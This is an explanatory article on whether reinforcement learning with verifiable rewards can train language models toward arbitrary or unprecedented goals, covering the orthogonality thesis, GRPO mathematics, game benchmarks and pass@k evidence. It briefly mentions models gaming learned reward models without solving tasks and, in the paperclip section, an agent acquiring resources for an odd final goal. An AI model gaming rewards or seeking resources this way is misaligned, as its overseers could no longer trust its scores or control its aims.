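# Can reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards make a language model competent at any objective?

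## Prompting a model toward a goal and training it on one

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model by scoring its outputs with a computer program and adjusting the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers use it mainly for mathematics, programming and tasks that software agents carry out over many steps, but the method isn't specific to those subjects. It needs a task, a model and a program that turns each outcome into a number, and someone could write such a program for a goal that no person has ever pursued.

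A language model that does badly when prompted to pursue a strange goal may or may not become competent through training on that goal. Its first abilities come from text that people wrote, which covers some goals far better than others. If the model is a general problem solver that lacks practice, training on a score should close the gap. If its competence instead consists of patterns of human problem solving, training would have little to reinforce where human text contains no relevant pattern. Which explanation is right affects which goals we should expect a capable AI system to pursue well, and so which dangers deserve planning.

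### The orthogonality thesis

The philosophical claim behind the question is the orthogonality thesis, which Nick Bostrom named in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go together with "more or less any final goal", where a final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, and almost every point on it represents a possible agent. His examples of final goals include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and calculating the decimals of pi forever.

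Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end, without any judgement about which ends are worth having. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this man irrational, but in Bostrom's sense he can still be highly intelligent, since he may plan flawlessly for what he does care about. Experiments with RLVR measure competence in the same narrow sense.

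Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very unintelligent system may not have enough memory for complex motivations, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. An agent may also not really "have" a goal unless the goal plays a working part in its decisions. He adds in a footnote that the thesis is about logical possibility, and that giving a superintelligent agent an arbitrary goal could still be hard in practice. An experiment with RLVR tests only what one training procedure produces from one kind of starting model, so the thesis would stand even if RLVR failed on some goal. Success on many unusual goals would show a practical way to build some of the agents that are possible under the thesis.

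Prompting a language model toward different goals does not settle whether its skill is independent of the goal, though people sometimes cite it as an example of orthogonality. Without retraining, the same model will help a user win a chess game or lose one convincingly to a child, and will write an advertisement for a product or a complaint about it. One sentence of instruction changes the goal, and the skill seems to stay the same. But people have pursued all of these goals and written about them at length, so the model may have learned the skill and the goal together. Prompted models often do much worse at goals with little precedent in human text.

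### Changing the input and changing the weights

A language model is a mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. To write an answer, software picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are often billions of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, an optimizer sets these weights by working through a very large collection of text and changing them so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability.

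Pretraining rewards a model for copying its training text faithfully, including the hesitations and errors. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured how faithful the copy is by training small models from scratch on 9 million written records of a puzzle game they fully controlled. In most games, a key opens a locked chest four times out of five. In a few, the lock has changed and only another tool, such as a hammer, opens it. A failed key looks the same in both cases. The scripted player in the records switched to the hammer at a rate equal to the probability that the lock had changed, given the failures so far. When the lock changed in 5% of games, this rate was 21% after one failure and 57% after two. The pretrained models assigned the hammer probabilities of 22% and 56%.

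The researchers then trained the same models with a reward for winning. The share for the hammer fell from 22% to 10% after one failure with the key and rose from 56% to 77% after two. Staying with the key wins more often after one failure, and switching to the hammer wins more often after two, so both changes moved the models toward the better choice and away from the proportions in their training text. These models had about 10 million weights and played in a tiny artificial language, which is far from a commercial system. But they can be compared exactly with a perfect copy of their training text, while no one knows what such a copy would look like for a commercial system.

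A "base model" is the model before the reinforcement learning under discussion. Some researchers start from a model that has only been pretrained. More often, according to *Hybrid-LoRA* (2026), they start from one that has also gone through supervised fine-tuning, which is further next-token training on examples of good answers.

A prompt is the text that a user or developer gives the model before it responds. It can state a goal, explain rules and include solved examples. A prompt changes the model's input but not its weights, so it can only bring out what the weights already make likely, and its effect ends when it is removed. Training changes the weights, and that change remains for every later input. RLVR uses both, because the model also receives its tasks through prompts during training.

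*Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) compares prompting and training on the same puzzles. The researchers used software to generate new problems of five kinds, such as alphabetizing up to ten random strings of letters, and a program checked the answers. They tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model with 3 billion weights, with the problem alone, with solved examples in the prompt, and after 500 steps of training with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the standard algorithm for RLVR. The table gives the percentage of new problems the model solved.

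| Task | Problem alone | With solved examples in the prompt | After GRPO training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 1.3 | 8.7 | 53.3 |
| Spelling a word backward | 4.3 | 4.0 | 51.0 |
| Making 24 from four numbers | 4.3 | 6.7 | 48.0 |
| Finding the rule behind a row of numbers | 4.7 | 2.0 | 26.0 |
| Transforming a grid of numbers | 1.3 | 5.0 | 6.0 |

Training raised the score far more than examples did on four of the tasks, and on two of those four the examples slightly lowered it. On grids of numbers, training scored only one point higher than a prompt with examples. Some of the improvement may also come from better formatting rather than better puzzle solving, since training gave a small reward for correctly formatted answers and a model can lose points for a right answer in the wrong format.

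The same researchers' results on Q, a terse programming language with little public code, show how much the choice of measure can matter. Training raised the share of syntactically valid programs from 3.1% to 89.1%, but the share of problems solved only from zero to 5.0%. None of these tasks is strange by human standards, since people have sorted words and written about sorting for centuries.

### One update, step by step

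RLVR repeats one short cycle thousands of times. For a single problem it goes like this:

1. The training software gives the model a problem and samples a group of attempts, each of them a complete output. Because sampling is random, the attempts differ. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, used groups of eight, a common size.
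2. A program, the verifier, gives each attempt a score, the verifiable reward. For mathematics the verifier may compare the final answer with a known one. For code it may run tests, and for a game it can read off the result.
3. The software subtracts the group's mean score from every score. The result is the attempt's advantage, which is positive if the attempt did better than its group and negative if it did worse.
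4. The optimizer changes the weights so that attempts with a positive advantage become more probable and attempts with a negative advantage less probable.

The mathematics behind the last two steps is the policy gradient, a standard result in reinforcement learning. ("Policy" is the field's word for whatever chooses the actions, in this case the model.) In one formula:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;=\;\mathbb{E}\big[\,(r(x,y)-b)\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big]$$

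Here $x$ is a problem, $y$ an attempt, $r(x,y)$ the verifier's score, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ produces that attempt for that problem. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over problems and the model's attempts. RLVR tries to maximize the average score $\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]$, and the left side is the direction to move the weights to raise this average fastest. The right side is a way to estimate that direction from samples. Each attempt contributes the change in the weights that would make it more likely, multiplied by its score minus a baseline $b$, and the estimate is the average of these contributions.

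The score enters the formula only as a number. The optimizer needs no access to the verifier's internals and no explanation of why an attempt scored well, so the same procedure can run unchanged on algebra, a board game or a newly invented rule. The formula does not guarantee that the score will rise quickly, or at all, from a given starting point.

The baseline $b$ makes the estimate less noisy without changing its direction on average, as long as $b$ does not depend on the attempt itself. GRPO uses the group's mean score as the baseline. This mean does depend on each attempt, because it includes that attempt's score, but the dependence only changes the size of the step. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that subtracting the mean of a group of $G$ attempts gives the same result as subtracting the mean of the other attempts and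 multiplying by $(G-1)/G$.

GRPO as researchers usually run it has two further parts, both of which limit how much training changes the model. One caps how much a single round of updates can gain from changing a token's probability. The other penalizes the model for drifting away from a reference copy of itself. Neither provides information about the task, and Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues left out the penalty.

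Suppose exactly one of eight attempts at a problem succeeds, with a correct answer scoring 1 and a wrong one scoring 0. The mean score is 1/8, so the successful attempt has an advantage of 1 − 1/8 = 7/8, and each of the seven failures has an advantage of 0 − 1/8 = −1/8. The advantages always add up to zero, so the update pushes strongly toward the success and weakly away from each failure. With four successes and four failures, the advantages would be 1/2 and −1/2.

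If all eight attempts fail, the mean is 0 and every advantage is 0 − 0 = 0, so the scores contribute nothing to the update. This happens even if one attempt went wrong in its last line and another in its first, because a verifier that marks only right and wrong gives both a zero. Partial credit, such as a score for the share of tests passed, would tell them apart. Eight successes also leave every advantage at zero, but in that case the model had little left to learn from the problem. Bay and Yearick calculate from recorded success rates on 215,608 mathematics problems that 44% of groups of eight would be all correct or all incorrect.

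The advantage also applies to an attempt as a whole, so every token in the successful attempt gets the same factor of 7/8, whether it belongs to the decisive step or to a pointless detour. Training can distinguish the two only over many groups, because decisive steps appear more often in successes than in failures and detours do not.

Some versions of the algorithm, including the original GRPO, divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores, a measure of how much the scores differ. In the example with one success, the standard deviation is √7/8, or about 0.33, so the division turns 7/8 and −1/8 into roughly 2.65 and −0.38. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) treats the division as a source of bias and proposes a variant without it, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"). The choice affects how much weight hard problems get. By Bay and Yearick's formulas, a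 group with one success in eight counts about two thirds as much as an evenly split group with the division, and about 44% as much without it. The division therefore helps with problems that the model rarely solves. It does nothing when all eight attempts fail, because the standard deviation is also zero and there is no difference to enlarge.

### Where the method came from

Language-model developers first used reinforcement learning to make models more agreeable to people. They collected human judgements of which of two answers was better, trained a second model (a reward model) to predict those judgements, and used its predictions as the score. The usual algorithm was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains another network, about as large as the language model, to estimate how well an attempt is likely to turn out. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, which replaces that network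 with the mean score of a group of attempts at the same question (64 in that paper). *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) estimates that this cuts memory and computation roughly in half. The scores in *DeepSeekMath* still came from a learned reward model, so GRPO was in use before it became associated with the name RLVR.

The name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" comes from Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, an open project for turning pretrained models into assistants. They kept the existing set-up for reinforcement learning but replaced the reward model with a function that checks the answer and gives a reward of 10 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. They used PPO to train on roughly 30,000 problems, which covered school mathematics, competition mathematics and instructions that a program can check. They acknowledged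 that others had already trained models this way for mathematics alone. The gains on a test of school mathematics were modest. A model with 8 billion weights went from 84.3% to 87.6%, and one with 70 billion stayed at 93.5%. Both had already been trained on examples and then on preferences.

Two months later, a model trained without those stages showed a much larger effect. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, applied GRPO directly to a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and named the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The developers supplied no worked solutions because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model would try. They used a short template to instruct the model to write out its reasoning and then an answer, and they rewarded both correct answers and adherence to that format. They avoided learned reward models for this training because they had observed that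 a heavily optimized model finds ways to score well on them without solving the problem.

Each of the 10,400 training steps used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, for a total of more than 5 million attempts. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although this training included no demonstrations of either. The result is strong evidence that a score can replace worked examples, but weaker evidence about unfamiliar goals, because the base model already solved almost one in six of the competition problems and people have published many solutions to similar ones.

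In 2026 developers use RLVR largely to train agents, models that work through a task over many turns using tools. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) comes with openly available tasks and matching verifiers, and *Envs-FORGE* (2026) uses GRPO on command-line tasks whose own tests supply the reward. According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), rewards on such long tasks are sparse and hard to verify, and training can stall or collapse.

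## What makes an objective unprecedented

DeepSeek-R1-Zero improved at competition mathematics, a subject that people have written about for generations. An objective is unprecedented when human text offers few or no examples of anyone pursuing it successfully. Four things about a task can be unfamiliar:

- the notation, if the task comes in symbols or a format that the model has rarely seen
- the rules, if actions have different results from the ones people have written about
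- the score, if the outcome that counts as success is one that people rarely aim for
- the strategy, if a high score takes a method that people have not written down

Whoever designs a task chooses its notation, rules and score. The best strategy then follows from the rules and the score:

$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{T,\pi}\,[\,r\,]$$

Here $\pi$ is a way of choosing actions, $T$ is the set of rules, $r$ is the score of a finished attempt, and $\mathbb{E}_{T,\pi}$ is the average over attempts that use $\pi$ under those rules. The formula does not include the notation used to write the task, so renaming every chess piece leaves the best moves the same once translated. Changing the rules or the score may change the best strategy completely or not at all, so an odd-looking task does not necessarily need an odd method.

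Game designers can vary these parts separately. *Language and Experience* (Colas, Mills and colleagues, 2025) describes simple video games in a language that has separate entries for the effects of collisions and the conditions for winning. A designer can make yellow objects deadly without changing which objects the player must eliminate. By the paper's count, a game with only five kinds of object allows more than 10<sup>20</sup> combinations of rules and winning conditions. Nobody has played most of these games, but playing them means steering one object toward some things and away from others, as in a great many video games.

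### Paperclips, lost chess games and stolen lunches

Maximizing the number of paperclips is a stock example of a strange goal in writing about AI risk. An agent with this goal would probably begin by raising money, buying wire, building factories and cutting costs, all of which business books describe at length. Only its motive is odd, since manufacturers normally make paperclips to earn money. Bostrom, in the paper that named the orthogonality thesis, also argues that agents with very different final goals would share many intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources. The strategy might become unfamiliar at a scale that no company has reached, but a model could be very good at making paperclips long before it reached that scale.

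Trying to lose at chess reverses the score but keeps the same board and moves. Against an opponent who is trying to win, this takes little skill, because a player who can recognize a good move can also pick a bad one. If the opponent is also trying to lose, the task is hard, because the player has to force the opponent to deliver checkmate. Little has been written about how to do that, apart from a small tradition of composed problems. The same reversed score can therefore require a familiar or an unfamiliar strategy, depending on whether the opponent is trying to win or lose.

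The board game Othello has a similar variant. *The Othello AI Arena* (Kim, 2025) proposes a contest in which programs get about 60 seconds to analyze a changed version of the game before playing it. In one version, Reverse Othello, the player with the fewest pieces wins. Kim groups this with rule changes such as new ways of capturing, but the legal moves stay the same and only the scoring differs. The reversal still affects strategy. A corner piece can never be flipped, which makes it valuable in ordinary Othello but a liability in the reversed game.

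*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of newly written text games, includes an office game called SynergyCorp in which stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player win promotion and hard work does not. The player has 30 actions to win over a series of bosses. Visible desk traits indicate which actions a boss prefers, repeating an action weakens its effect, and stealing lunch and then using buzzwords earns a bonus. Ordinary knowledge of offices leads to wrong guesses about what works. But once a player has learned the rules, the plan is the conventional one of reading the clues, choosing the matching action and not repeating it too often.

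Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 scored 91.7% of the maximum in SynergyCorp on its best attempts, averaged over three trials, while the best human player scored 91.2%. Li and colleagues searched the logs of eleven combinations of model and software for evidence that the model had worked out each rule. None of the logs, including Kimi K3's, contained complete evidence that the model had found the bonus for lunch followed by buzzwords. A model may have found this rule, the game's strangest, without writing it down, but it seems possible to do very well without mastering it.

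Writing programs for an invented machine, as in the puzzle game Manufactoria, requires both a new programming language and new methods that suit the machine, but the programs are scored in the ordinary way, by whether they work. A model can also learn notation and strategy unequally during training. In the experiment by Agashe and colleagues, the model learned the syntax of Q far better than it learned to solve problems in it.

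| Case | Notation | Rules | Score | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizing paperclips | familiar | familiar | unfamiliar | familiar |
| Losing at chess to someone who wants to win | familiar | familiar | reversed | familiar |
| Losing at chess to someone who wants to lose | familiar | familiar | reversed | mostly unfamiliar |
| Winning promotion by stealing lunch | familiar | unfamiliar | familiar | familiar once the player knows the rules |
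| Programming an invented machine | unfamiliar | unfamiliar | familiar | unfamiliar |

An unfamiliar strategy is the hardest for a model because it has no worked example to imitate. An unfamiliar score adds almost no difficulty by itself if the prompt states it clearly. Unfamiliar rules fall in between, because the model has to discover any that aren't stated and keep applying the rules when they conflict with its habits. Success at an objective that sounds strange, such as maximizing paperclips, would therefore be weak evidence that training can make a model competent at any objective.

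### How prompted models cope with unfamiliar rules

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues, 2023) found that language models perform substantially worse when a task changes familiar assumptions. The models of that time are now several generations old, but newer ones show a similar weakness in at least some settings.

*Code over Words* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested it with the puzzle game Baba Is You. The game's rules are written in blocks of text on the board, and the player can change the rules by pushing the blocks. "Wall is stop" makes walls solid, while "wall is you" puts the player in control of the walls. The researchers generated levels whose rules matched common sense, levels whose rules contradicted it (for instance, by making lava safe), and levels in which the player had to change the rules partway through. The model could always see the rules, and it either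 chose its moves directly or wrote a program to solve the level. The table shows the percentage of levels solved.

| Player | Rules match common sense | Rules contradict it | Rules change during play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, choosing moves | 62.2 | 13.3 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, writing a program | 71.1 | 31.1 | 28.0 |
| Llama-3-70B, choosing moves | 15.6 | 6.7 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3-70B, writing a program | 53.3 | 26.7 | 18.0 |
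| People, after a tutorial video | 95.6 | 82.2 | 78.0 |

Contradictory rules lowered performance by about 13 percentage points for people and about 49 for Gemini 3 Pro when it chose moves directly. Both sets of levels used the same notation and had the same aim, so the drop comes mainly from the rules and whatever changes of plan they require.

In a separate test, Xu and colleagues compared the probabilities a model gave to the move implied by the rules and the move suggested by common sense. For Llama-3-70B, the rule-following move was 18 percentage points less likely than the common-sense move when the prompt stated the rules in ordinary sentences, and 29 points more likely when it stated them as code. The researchers conclude that words such as "wall" call up associations that interfere with reasoning the model could otherwise do. This explanation fits the single-move test well, but it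 explains less of the gain from writing programs to solve whole levels, since a running program can also do calculations that the model would otherwise have to work through in text. Nor did every model gain, as GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, solved fewer than 10% of the levels in every category with either method.

The same researchers then used supervised fine-tuning, without reinforcement learning, to train a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 600 pairs of examples. Each pair showed the same board under contradictory rules, with correct code for each version. The trained model wrote code for the current rules, and an ordinary search program used that code to plan the moves. Together they solved 75.6% of the levels with contradictory rules, compared with 2.2% when the original model chose moves directly. Conventional search could solve most of these levels once it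 had an accurate description of the rules, so the unfamiliar rules had been a larger obstacle than the strategy.

Learn2Play Bench gives a model its goal and possible actions, but the model has to find out the rules by playing. In half of the benchmark's twenty games the same situation repeats, and in the other half the characters, objects or layout change while the underlying rules stay fixed. The model plays each game five times in a row, or ten times for the five hardest, and can carry what it has learned from one attempt to the next, though its weights do not change.

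Li and colleagues ran each series three times and expressed the scores as a percentage of a reference score, which is the exact maximum for 14 games and a partial result or an estimate for the other six. They recruited 21 to 30 college students to play each game. A harness is the software that passes game text to the model, stores its notes and carries out its actions, and the choice of harness made a considerable difference. OpenCode is an open-source harness for programming agents, while Claude Code and Codex come from the companies whose models they run here.

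| Player | Best attempt | Average attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 74.3 | 54.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenCode | 57.0 | 41.1 |
| GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode | 34.0 | 22.3 |
| Top student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 |
| All students | 43.6 | 31.2 |

The best students still scored higher than the best agents, though this is a demanding comparison because it picks the top student separately for each game. The strongest agents scored almost twice as high as the average student, but they could write and run programs and the students could not. The agents also learned as they went along. Opus 5.5 scored 23 points higher on its last attempts in a series than on its first.

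Knowing the rules did not always lead to a good plan. In a game about an inn, Opus 5 correctly noted which guests could not stay in certain rooms or next to each other, but it gave each new arrival whatever room was safe at the time and had nowhere left for a later guest. On its next attempt, it decided to keep some rooms free. In another game, it concluded from one failed combination of gems that it should never combine gems of that grade, and it kept repeating recipes it already knew.

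ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small visual games, also leaves out the goal. The system prompt includes an instruction to win but no description of what counts as winning. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the games avoid words, numbers and cultural symbols and rely on basic ideas such as objects, geometry and simple physics. To check that the games differed from one another, the designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two completed every level.

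The score depends on efficiency as well as success. For each completed level, the foundation divides a human baseline action count by the model's action count, then squares the result. A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for that level. The best model at the launch in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to the paper's April revision.

Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward notes it has chosen to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize also observed that the model wrote down the mechanics of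 unfamiliar games as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. Anyone who argues that prompted models cannot handle games with unknown rules and goals now has to explain this result.

### Two readings of a prompted failure

When a prompted model fails at an unfamiliar objective, it may lack the ability, or it may have the ability but the prompt or harness does not bring it out. Training would have to build the ability in the first case, but might only need to make it more reliable in the second.

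Some failures clearly belonged to the second kind. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) described the effect of keeping GPT-5.6 Sol's earlier reasoning and condensing its long conversations. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol solved all six with these settings on. OpenAI has an interest in showing its own model and software at their best, but ARC Prize's results for Astra support the same conclusion. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 percentage points more than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

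In SynergyCorp, Claude Opus 5 reached 27.7% on its best attempts when a simple program put the full record of earlier attempts into each prompt, and 86.1% in OpenCode. The weights were the same both times, so the lower score understated what the model could do.

When a different harness improves a result, though, part of the ability may have come from the harness. OpenCode lets a model run calculations and check a plan before acting. A harness can also contain a good deal of its designers' understanding of a game, which is why *ARC-AGI-3* excludes specially built harnesses from the official ranking. On a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% with no harness and 97.1% with a hand-built one. On another game, it scored 0.0% with and without the harness. The second game may have required an ability that the model lacked, or a harness that nobody had built.

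More prompting cannot settle whether a model already has an ability. However many prompts fail, another wording might work. Success can be just as ambiguous, because if the prompt explains the strategy, the model may have shown only that it can follow instructions. A hint gives less help than a full explanation, but no natural line separates helping a model use an ability from making up for its absence.

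Small tests also make it hard to tell a low success rate from zero. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, choosing moves directly, solved none of the 50 Baba Is You levels in which rules change during play. A model with a 1% chance of success on each level would fail all 50 about 60% of the time, since 0.99<sup>50</sup> is roughly 0.6. The difference between 1% and zero matters for training, because GRPO with a right-or-wrong score needs an occasional success to learn from.

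Today's prompted models have also had extensive training beyond imitating text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model partly to major investments in reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues suggest that models do better in Claude Code and Codex partly because their developers trained them in those harnesses. A test that changes no weights can therefore still measure the effects of earlier reinforcement learning, so comparing a prompted model with one trained further does not isolate RLVR from pretraining.

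This also makes a prompted success harder to interpret. *ARC-AGI-3* argued at launch that reasoning models could automate any domain that the base model knew well enough and that offered exact feedback, and that their reasoning remained tied to that knowledge. Astra's later score on games that the foundation keeps private looks like evidence that the tie is less close. However, the same paper describes how developers could extend a model's knowledge to a whole type of puzzle by having a model invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then training on the successful reasoning, and repeating this for millions of puzzles.

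The foundation believes that something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, whether or not developers intended it. As evidence it cites Gemini 3 Deep Think, which used the benchmark's number code for colors in its reasoning although the prompt had not mentioned the code. If Astra's training included many games resembling those in ARC-AGI-3, its score would show what such training can achieve, but not how far the gains extend to other kinds of task. If the training included no such games, the score would be much stronger evidence of a general ability to work out unfamiliar objectives. Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by counting how often a model already succeeds at a single objective over many attempts, then training it on that objective themselves.

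## How to tell a new ability from a more reliable old one

When training raises a model's score on an objective, the model may only have become more consistent. Sharpening increases the frequency of solutions the base model already produces occasionally. Discovery makes the model reliably produce solutions the base model does not produce within a stated, feasible number of attempts. If RLVR can only sharpen, it will help with an unprecedented objective only when the base model already sometimes finds a solution.

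Accuracy on a single attempt rises whether training adds a new ability or makes an old one more reliable. To tell which happened, researchers give the base model many attempts at each problem and check whether it ever succeeds.

### Pass@k

The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

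$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 8% in 8 attempts (pass@8) and about 92% in 256 (pass@256). Suppose training raises the success rate per attempt from 1% to 90%. To a user who asks once, the model seems to have gained an ability. But someone with the base model and a verifier could already find a solution about 92% of the time by sampling 256 attempts, so training may have added only reliability.

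Nobody knows $p$ exactly, so researchers estimate pass@k from a sample. They draw $n$ attempts, where $n$ is at least $k$, count the successes $c$, and compute

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k}=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The denominator is the number of ways to pick $k$ of the $n$ attempts, and the numerator is the number of those picks that contain only failures. With 10 attempts, 2 successes and $k=3$, 56 of the 120 picks contain only failures, so the estimate is 53%. The estimator is unbiased because any particular pick of three is a set of three independent attempts, which all fail with probability $(1-p)^3$. Putting the observed rate of 2/10 into the first formula would give 49%, but this method gives estimates that are too low on average. When $k$ equals $n$, the estimate for a single problem is 1 if any attempt succeeds and 0 otherwise, so one lucky success can change it from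 0 to 1.

Benchmark scores average pass@k over many problems, and this average depends on how the successes are spread across the problems. If one model has a 50% chance of solving each problem on each attempt, and another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, both have a pass@1 of 50%. The first model's pass@10 is 99.9%, while the second's is still 50%.

### The base model catches up

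Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to compare models before and after RLVR. For mathematics, they tested pretrained Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, a version of Qwen2.5 specialized for mathematics, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. Most of the trained counterparts came from public projects that used GRPO or a variant. For programming and for geometry problems with pictures, they started from models that had already gone through instruction tuning. They drew 128 attempts per problem on the easier mathematics benchmarks and up to 1,024 on the harder ones. They used the same prompt before and after training, with no solved examples.

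With one attempt per problem, the trained models solved more problems than the base models. As the number of attempts grew into the tens and hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Results on programming and visual problems followed the same pattern.

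The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves with GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-level mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others. The table gives the results in percent.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Most of the gain in single-attempt accuracy (pass@1) came in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 barely moved. The later steps raised pass@1 by about 3 points and lowered pass@256 by more than 4. Yue and colleagues also compared six training algorithms on these problems. All six more than doubled pass@1, and their pass@256 scores ended between 67.0% and 69.7%, some above the base model's score and some below it. These results are stronger evidence that RLVR did not widen the range of solvable problems than that it always narrows that range.

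Lists of the solved problems support the same conclusion. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 at least once and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model failed to solve four that the base model could solve and solved one that it couldn't.

A trained model's attempts tend to resemble one another, so each additional attempt adds less. That could make the base model look stronger when both models get many attempts, even if the trained model's best reasoning were better. Yue and colleagues tested this by making the trained model's choice of tokens more random until its output was about as varied as the base model's. The trained model improved slightly with many attempts but still did worse than the base model.

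They then asked whether the trained model's solutions were already likely under the base model, using perplexity:

$$\text{PPL}(y\mid x)=\exp\Big(-\tfrac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the solution $y$, and a low perplexity means the base model assigns those tokens high probability. For two AIME problems, the researchers sampled 16 solutions from each model. The trained model's solutions had perplexities in the lower part of the range for the base model's solutions. The researchers conclude that the trained model's reasoning paths were already in the base model's distribution.

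This is the weakest part of the paper's evidence, because it covers only two problems and perplexity averages over tokens. In a 1,000-token solution, lowering the probability of one decisive token from nearly 1 to 1 in 10,000 raises the perplexity by less than 1% but makes the whole solution about 10,000 times less likely. The repeated sampling is better evidence because it counts complete solutions.

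Distillation trains one model on solutions written by a stronger one. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every k, while a model trained by RLVR from the same base did not. Distillation can therefore teach a small model solutions that it would otherwise hardly ever produce. The comparison doesn't show where DeepSeek-R1, which was itself trained with reinforcement learning, got its abilities.

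In a later talk at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Yue and colleagues extended the comparison to a model with 72 billion weights and to Magistral Medium, a much stronger model trained by RLVR, and reported the same pattern. They limited the conclusion to current methods. On the website for *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, they say they did not claim that reinforcement learning cannot go beyond the base model, and that larger models and more data could change the outcome.

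### Zero probability and very small probability

There is also a theoretical argument that RLVR cannot discover anything. RLVR is "on-policy", meaning that it learns only from the model's own attempts, so a solution the model has zero probability of producing never receives a score or contributes to an update. The outputs with probability above zero are called the distribution's support. If the argument is right, training can shift probability within the base model's support but cannot extend it.

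Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, give a precise version. They look for the distribution that reaches a target success rate on a question while staying as close as possible to the base model's distribution $q$. If the base model's success rate is $c$ and the higher target rate is $\rho$, the new distribution works out as

$$\pi(y\mid x)=q(y\mid x)\times\begin{cases}\rho/c & \text{if } y \text{ is correct}\\ (1-\rho)/(1-c) & \text{if } y \text{ is wrong}\end{cases}$$

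The probability of every correct answer grows by the same factor. When the success rate rises from 1% to 90%, each correct answer becomes 90 times as likely and each wrong one about a tenth as likely. Because the probabilities are multiplied, an answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero.

A language model gives no string a probability of exactly zero. Its last step, the softmax, turns each token's raw score into a probability using an exponential, which is always positive. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and say that training can raise correct answers from negligible to observable probability without changing the support in the strict sense. Sampling software often cuts off the least likely tokens, as both research teams did in their tests, but a developer can disable the cut-off during training.

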